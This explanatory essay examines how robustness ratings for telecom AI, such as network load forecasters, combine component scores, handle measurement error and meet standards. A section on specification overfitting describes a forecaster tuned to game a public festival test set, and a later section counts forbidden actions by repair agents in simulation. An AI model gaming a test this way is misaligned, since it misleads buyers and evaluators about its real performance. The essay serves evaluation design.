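The equal-weight mean is 0.823 for A and 0.810 for B, so A ranks first. But if the floor for input shift were 70% instead of 50%, the input-shift scores would be 0.37 for A and 0.67 for B, and B would lead by 0.766 to 0.739. A higher floor spreads the same results further apart, which has much the same effect as giving the component more weight.

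This total also covers integrity and reliability, so calling it a robustness rating would mislead buyers, who might assume that A copes better with crowds. The total leaves out concept drift, which is hard to test in advance, so the scheme can deal with drift only by ending the rating when an alarm goes off.

### What each rule for combining scores assumes

Here are five rules applied to the same scores:

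| Rule | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 0.823 | 0.810 | A |
| Mean with half the weight on input shift | 0.773 | 0.808 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.809 | 0.810 | B, barely |
| Root-mean-square formula, as in TEC's fairness score | 0.771 | 0.810 | B |
| Minimum | 0.62 | 0.80 | B |

An equal-weight mean assumes that a point gained on one component makes up for a point lost on any other. A is 0.18 behind on input shift but 0.22 ahead on the other two components together, so its mean is higher. The assumption is reasonable if the harms add up, as they do when every failure costs only money.

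Unequal weights keep that assumption but change how much a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. If integrity and reliability split the remaining weight evenly, B takes the lead once input shift carries more than about 38% of the total. Equal weights give input shift 33%, and few experts could justify choosing that figure over 38%.

The geometric mean treats equal percentage changes as equal, and a score of zero on any component makes the total zero. The root-mean-square formula penalizes A for its one large shortfall. The minimum suits a system that fails whenever any one of its parts fails. It allows no compensation because it ignores everything except the weakest component, so B would still score 0.80 if its integrity and reliability were both perfect.

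Measurement error also affects the minimum more than the mean. Suppose a product's true score is 0.81 on all three components and each measurement has a standard error of 0.04. The lowest measured score will average about 0.78, so the product loses 0.03 by chance alone. More components would increase this loss.

Uncertainty also affects the ranking. Suppose the festival hours count as 200 independent tests, and ignore any uncertainty about downtime. At 95% confidence, the equal-weight means are then 0.82 ± 0.04 for A and 0.81 ± 0.04 for B, so they give no reason to prefer A. Giving input shift half the weight puts B ahead by 0.035, but with a margin of error of about 0.07, this still does not clearly separate them. On input shift alone, B leads by 0.18 ± 0.14, so the tests do show that B copes better with festivals, which an operator could not learn from the totals alone.

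### Minimum scores without a total

An alternative is to require a minimum score for each component and publish no total. If the middle tier required 0.70 on every component, B would pass and A would fail on input shift. The operator would not need to know the weights and could rely on every approved product to reach a minimum level in a crowd.

However, setting minimums also involves judging how important each test is. If the scheme required 0.60 on input shift and 0.85 on the other two tests, A would pass and B would fail. Under the first set of minimums, a product scoring 0.69, 1 and 1 would fail, while one scoring 0.70 on every test would pass. Suppliers would also have little reason to improve a product once it had passed.

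Because of measurement error, a product whose true score is exactly at the minimum would pass about half the time. The scheme could instead require the lower end of the uncertainty range to meet the minimum. B would still pass, with lower ends of about 0.72 for input shift and 0.73 for integrity. This requirement would also give suppliers a reason to pay for more tests, which narrow the range.

### How ITU-T has set weights

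ITU-T Recommendation M.3385, approved in April 2023, combines many assessments of a telecom system into one number. It rates the "intelligence level" of AI-assisted network management from 1 to 5. Japan adopted it in February 2026. The Telecommunication Technology Committee's *Intelligence levels evaluation framework of artificial intelligence enhanced telecom operation and management* (2026) is the Japanese edition and gives the full calculation.

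Assessors divide the work into small tasks and score each one. A task scores 1 if staff do it by hand, 2 if software follows fixed rules, and 3 if it follows policies that staff can reconfigure. It scores 4 if AI helps to set the policies, and 5 if AI creates and improves them by itself. The level is a weighted sum:

L = Σ_k d_k × Σ_j s_kj × Σ_i t_ji × S_i

Here S_i is the score of a task, t_ji is its weight within a group of tasks, s_kj is the weight of the group within one of five dimensions, and d_k is the weight of the dimension. The Recommendation's example covers 15 tasks in troubleshooting a 5G network:

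| Dimension | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the customer wants | 0.10 | 2.49 |
| Data collection | 0.26 | 4.00 |
| Analysis | 0.48 | 3.60 |
| Decision | 0.11 | 2.59 |
| Action | 0.05 | 3.40 |

The weighted total is 3.47, while equal weights on the five dimensions would give 3.22. One of the 15 tasks, simulating a repair before carrying it out, is an important safeguard but carries less than 4% of the weight. Cutting its score from 2 to 1 would lower the total by only 0.04.

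The weights in the example come from the analytic hierarchy process, a method that Saaty published in 1980. Experts compare two items at a time, which is easier than dividing 100% among all of them at once. Suppose an expert considers input shift twice as important as integrity and three times as important as reliability, and integrity twice as important as reliability. The assessor takes the geometric mean of each component's three ratios, counting 1 for the comparison with itself, and divides it by the sum of all three means:

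input shift: ∛(1 × 2 × 3) = 1.82, weight 0.54

integrity: ∛(½ × 1 × 2) = 1.00, weight 0.30

reliability: ∛(⅓ × ½ × 1) = 0.55, weight 0.16

These judgements do not quite fit together. If input shift matters twice as much as integrity, and integrity twice as much as reliability, then input shift should matter four times as much as reliability, not three. The method measures such conflicts with a consistency ratio:

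CR = (λ − n) / ((n − 1) × RI)

where n is the number of items, λ equals n if all the comparisons agree and rises as they conflict, and RI is the value that random comparisons would give on average (0.58 for three items). The ratio here is 0.008, well below the limit of 0.1. An expert who ranked input shift above integrity, integrity above reliability and reliability above input shift, each by a factor of two, would get 0.43 and have to think again.

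With these weights, B leads by 0.806 to 0.757. An expert with exactly the opposite priorities would be just as consistent, but that expert's weights would put A ahead by 0.881 to 0.814. The analytic hierarchy process can detect inconsistent judgements, but it cannot determine which of two consistent experts is right. The M.3385 example gives the final weights without the comparisons that produced them. A robustness rating should be published with both, so that buyers can see whose priorities it reflects.

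M.3385 measures how much of the work AI does, not how well the AI copes with change, so it is a precedent only for the arithmetic. A forecaster that rewrites its own policies could score 5 even if it failed at every festival. A fixed rule that keeps all carriers on in the afternoon would score 2, even though it would serve festival crowds better.

ITU-T has also been working since September 2020 on an "Artificial Intelligence Quotient", or A-IQ, for indexing and rating algorithms. According to ITU's *Framework for quality evaluation of conversational AI (C-AI) system* (2020), performance indicators would help network managers weigh an algorithm's costs and benefits before deploying it in the network. India and Orange support the work. Its title now covers only conversational AI, and it appears to be the draft that lists TEC's fairness score. The project was still under study in September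 2025, with completion planned for 2026. Its summary gives no formula, and it concerns quality of service and users' experience more than robustness.

### Whether robustness to one change carries over to another

A deeper problem with a single score for input shift, beyond its weight, is that testers can try only some of the possible shifts. Suppose forecaster A scores 0.62 on both festivals and storms, while a third forecaster, C, scores 0.95 on festivals and 0.29 on storms. They have the same average, but if the laboratory had tested only festivals, C would have looked far better than it is.

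Research on attacks gives some reason to expect such gaps. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 300 references led by China Telecom's AI institute, concludes that defences designed for fixed attack settings often work less well against attacks that adapt or that the designers had not seen. It cites a benchmark, OODRobustBench, that checks whether models trained to resist attacks still do so when both the data and the type of attack change. Most of this work concerns images and text. In the earlier results on image classifiers, resistance to artificial noise often carried over poorly to natural changes. Those results are a reason for caution about load forecasters, but they do not prove that load forecasters have the same weakness.

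Tamponi and colleagues make the argument more generally in their paper on Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but gives no metrics or thresholds. In a conceptual analysis, they examine the law and the planned standards, then compare two published studies of medical AI. Both studies used the same broad type of neural network to find disease in images. In the first, researchers looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested robustness with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a model to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. A high score in one study would give a hospital little information about how the model would do in the other study's test.

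The comparison shows that robustness tests can differ greatly between similar systems, but it is weaker evidence that they have to, since the tests also reflect what each group of researchers chose to study. A kidney cancer model might be used on patients unlike those it was trained on, and somebody might tamper with a chest X-ray, so an assessor could reasonably run both kinds of test on both models and report the results separately.

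Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would set common terms and principles, and standards for each domain would list the changes that matter there and suggest tests. A shared repository would hold recommended methods and benchmarks, and suppliers could propose additions between official updates. Separate ratings for each application, such as load forecasting, would fit this plan well.

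### Optimising for the test

Once a rating affects sales, suppliers have a reason to improve the score in whatever way is easiest. If all the festivals in a public test set begin at noon on summer Saturdays, a supplier could train its forecaster to leave every carrier on from noon on those days. The forecaster would get a perfect festival score, but it would waste electricity on Saturdays without a festival and fail at a concert on a Thursday evening.

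*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) calls it specification overfitting when a system improves on a stated measure at the expense of its main task or of the quality the measure was supposed to capture. The paper argues that the AI Act assumes, without saying so, that every requirement has an accurate metric and that changing a system to meet a specification will not make it worse overall. Neither assumption holds for the forecaster that learned about Saturdays.

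A survey of how researchers handle specification overfitting analysed 74 of the most cited papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured an additional property such as fairness or robustness. Researchers also tried to improve the property in 62 of the papers, and examined the effect on other measures in 48. But 59 papers gave no advice on how developers should use the measure, and only one gave a concrete recommendation for getting a better system overall. A body writing a telecom rating therefore could not simply copy an established method for preventing specification overfitting. The survey does not show how often the problem occurs in commercial products.

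Scores can also rise without deliberate gaming. Suppose a supplier trains 20 versions of a forecaster, all with a true score of 0.80, and the test has a standard error of 0.03. The best measured score among the 20 will average about 0.86. If the supplier submits that version and quotes its measured score, the rating will overstate the product's true score by about 0.06.

The rule for combining scores influences where suppliers spend their money. Under an equal-weight mean, A's supplier gains as much from raising the integrity score by 0.05 as from raising the input shift score by 0.05, so it will choose the cheaper improvement. Under the minimum, only a better input shift score would raise A's rating, which is an advantage when the weakest component is also the one that could hurt people.

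### The European standard on robustness

European standards bodies have not yet settled how suppliers should show that they meet Article 15. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a product meets the relevant requirements if it complies with harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal. Without such a standard, a supplier has to make its own case that its tests are adequate.

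For a while, prEN 18229-2 was the expected standard. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (December 2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, describes it as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (February 2026) reported that the working group had dealt with the last comments and would send its final version to the Commission before the public enquiry.

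By July, prEN 18229-2 was titled "Transparency", according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Robustness has moved to a new Part 5, which began on 4 August 2026 according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute. The page lists no draft. DIN gives the same start date for a separate Part 4 on accuracy. Its page for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary that describes transparency. A supplier following the Spanish guide could therefore order prEN 18229-2 and receive a document on transparency instead of robustness.

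Part 5 could move quickly if it reuses text from the earlier draft. ETUC reports that another AI Act standard, on quality management, drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support in an enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026. Standards bodies still adopted a version on 12 July, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Work on Part 5 began almost 16 months before the December 2027 deadline for Annex III systems.

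CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies responsible for these standards, allow an AI standard to skip its final vote if the enquiry is positive, and they leave the comments from the enquiry for the next version. The first edition could therefore still contain a robustness test that experts had said was easy to game.

### Requirements for a robustness audit

An audit of a rating checks whether the evidence supports the rating. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, October 2026) sets out what any method for such audits should cover. The researchers derived 43 requirements from 74 studies, selected from 2,890 search records, and asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. The practitioners agreed in about 81% of the 5,504 ratings, and 41 of the 43 requirements received strong support. The researchers added a 44th, on components and suppliers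 outside the organisation's control, in response to the practitioners' comments.

Evidence that a system is robust to one kind of change does not establish that it is robust to others. An auditor therefore needs a specific claim that names the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the pass mark. For example, a claim could state that "Forecaster B, version 3.2, makes the right decision in at least 85% of festival hours in cells with up to 5,000 phones". "Forecaster B scores 0.81" is too vague, because many different combinations of results could produce that score. To check it, an auditor would have to go back to the component scores and the tests behind them.

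Owotogbe and colleagues also stress that evidence can go out of date when the data, the model or its surroundings change, which supports giving every rating an expiry condition. They distinguish three levels of access: querying the system from outside, inspecting the model's internal workings, and reading the documents and code from its development. A rating should state which level the assessor had.

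Practitioners' support for the requirements is encouraging, but agreeing that an audit should cover something is easier than paying for it, and nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits. The search also included only studies that mentioned both practitioners and interviews or surveys, so it could have missed purely technical work on which tests predict failures. The requirements are a good checklist for designing an audit, but they don't specify which tests to use or what the pass marks should be.

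### Profiles, hidden tests and rotating test sets

Supporters of ratings can answer several of these objections by publishing a profile, which gives the score on each component instead of a total. An operator with many festival sites could then choose B, and one with quiet sites but frequent intrusions could choose A. Sometimes one product scores at least as well as the other on every component, and then no weights are needed to rank them.

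Profiles still require judgement. An operator's purchasing department will probably apply its own weights, and a small operator may not know which to choose. TEC could offer a simple calculator with the published scores so that buyers could see whether changing the weights changed the order. If B came first under most reasonable weights, the buyer would not need to settle on exact ones. For critical applications, TEC could set a minimum score for each component to stop buyers from trading away safety for a lower price.

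Keeping the festival records secret makes it harder for suppliers to optimise for the test. The laboratory also has to limit the number of attempts, because each result gives the supplier some information. In the earlier example, choosing the best of 20 versions inflated the score by about 0.06, but with only two versions the inflation would be less than 0.02.

If the test data are secret, a supplier with a poor score cannot check whether the laboratory made a mistake. The laboratory could publish its metrics and methods in advance and release the data once it stops using them.

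A rotating test set replaces some or all of its cases every year, so that a model tuned to last year's festivals gains little from it. Scores from different years are hard to compare, because one year's festivals may be harder than another's. To adjust for this, the laboratory can run the same reference model on both sets. If the reference model scores 0.70 on the old set and 0.64 on the new one, a product that scores 0.78 on the new set would have scored roughly 0.84 on the old one. This assumes that the harder festivals lower both models' scores by the same amount, so it would be safer to use several reference models of different designs.

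None of these measures can show how a product will cope with a kind of change that nobody has tested. If the hidden tests are all festivals, for example, they show only how it copes with festivals. A laboratory could reduce this weakness by also keeping the type of change secret. It could add a motorway closure one year and a power cut the next, as long as both fell within the stated operating conditions.

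### Language models and agents

The illustrative rating works only if an assessor can describe the usual inputs. A load forecaster receives the same counters every hour, so an assessor can compare festival hours with ordinary ones. A general-purpose language model has no fixed distribution from which to measure a shift, because its supplier may not disclose the training data and its users can ask it anything.

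ITU approved Recommendation ITU-T F.748.77, on assessing foundation models, in December 2025 and published it in March 2026. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, assessors work out what they need to evaluate, prepare the datasets and test environment, run the model, analyse the results and possibly publish them. They examine functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and usefulness in real applications, including how well the model handles errors and hostile inputs. Testing tools should give consistent results, use disclosed metrics and avoid favouring particular models.

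This list is sensible for a profile, but CADE mentions no weights, pass marks or formula for a total. The ISO/IEC methods have the same gap. Because the Recommendation covers foundation models in general, a telecom assessor would also have to add the networks, equipment and faults that matter to an operator.

Rating one application of the model is more workable. If an operator uses a language model to explain network alarms to its engineers, an assessor could collect 500 real questions and vary the wording, equipment names and language. AESIA's guide describes a similar test for software that detects false reports, in which testers randomly change 5% of the words in a report and check the classification again. As with a formal proof of local stability, a pass covers only reports close to those in the sample.

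Language models can also give different answers to the same question. If the alarm assistant is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, five engineers who ask the same question have only a 59% chance of all getting a correct answer. The assessor should therefore ask each question several times and publish how often the answers agree as well as how often they are right.

Agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, are harder still to rate. An agent's actions change the network, so the distribution of its later inputs depends partly on the agent itself. Small drops in accuracy also compound over many steps. Suppose an agent needs 20 correct steps to repair a fault. With 99% accuracy on each step and independent errors, it completes 82% of repairs. If unfamiliar equipment lowers its accuracy to 95%, it completes only 36%. A rating that reported only the drop per step,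 4 percentage points, would greatly understate the effect on the service.

Rating the outcome of whole tasks makes more sense. AESIA calls one relevant property reachability, which is whether a system's decisions lead to the states it should reach or to failures it should avoid. Testers could run a repair agent in a simulated network with different faults and equipment, then count how often it restored service and how often it did something forbidden, such as switching off the basic layer of coverage. The rate of forbidden actions should have its own limit and never be averaged with other results. Even after 300 independent runs without a forbidden action, the true rate could still be about 1%.

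The result would apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. If the operator rents the model from an outside company, that company may update it without the operator noticing. The practitioners surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues wanted audits to cover this kind of dependency. To keep the rating valid, the operator would need a contract that either fixes the model's version or requires notice of every change.
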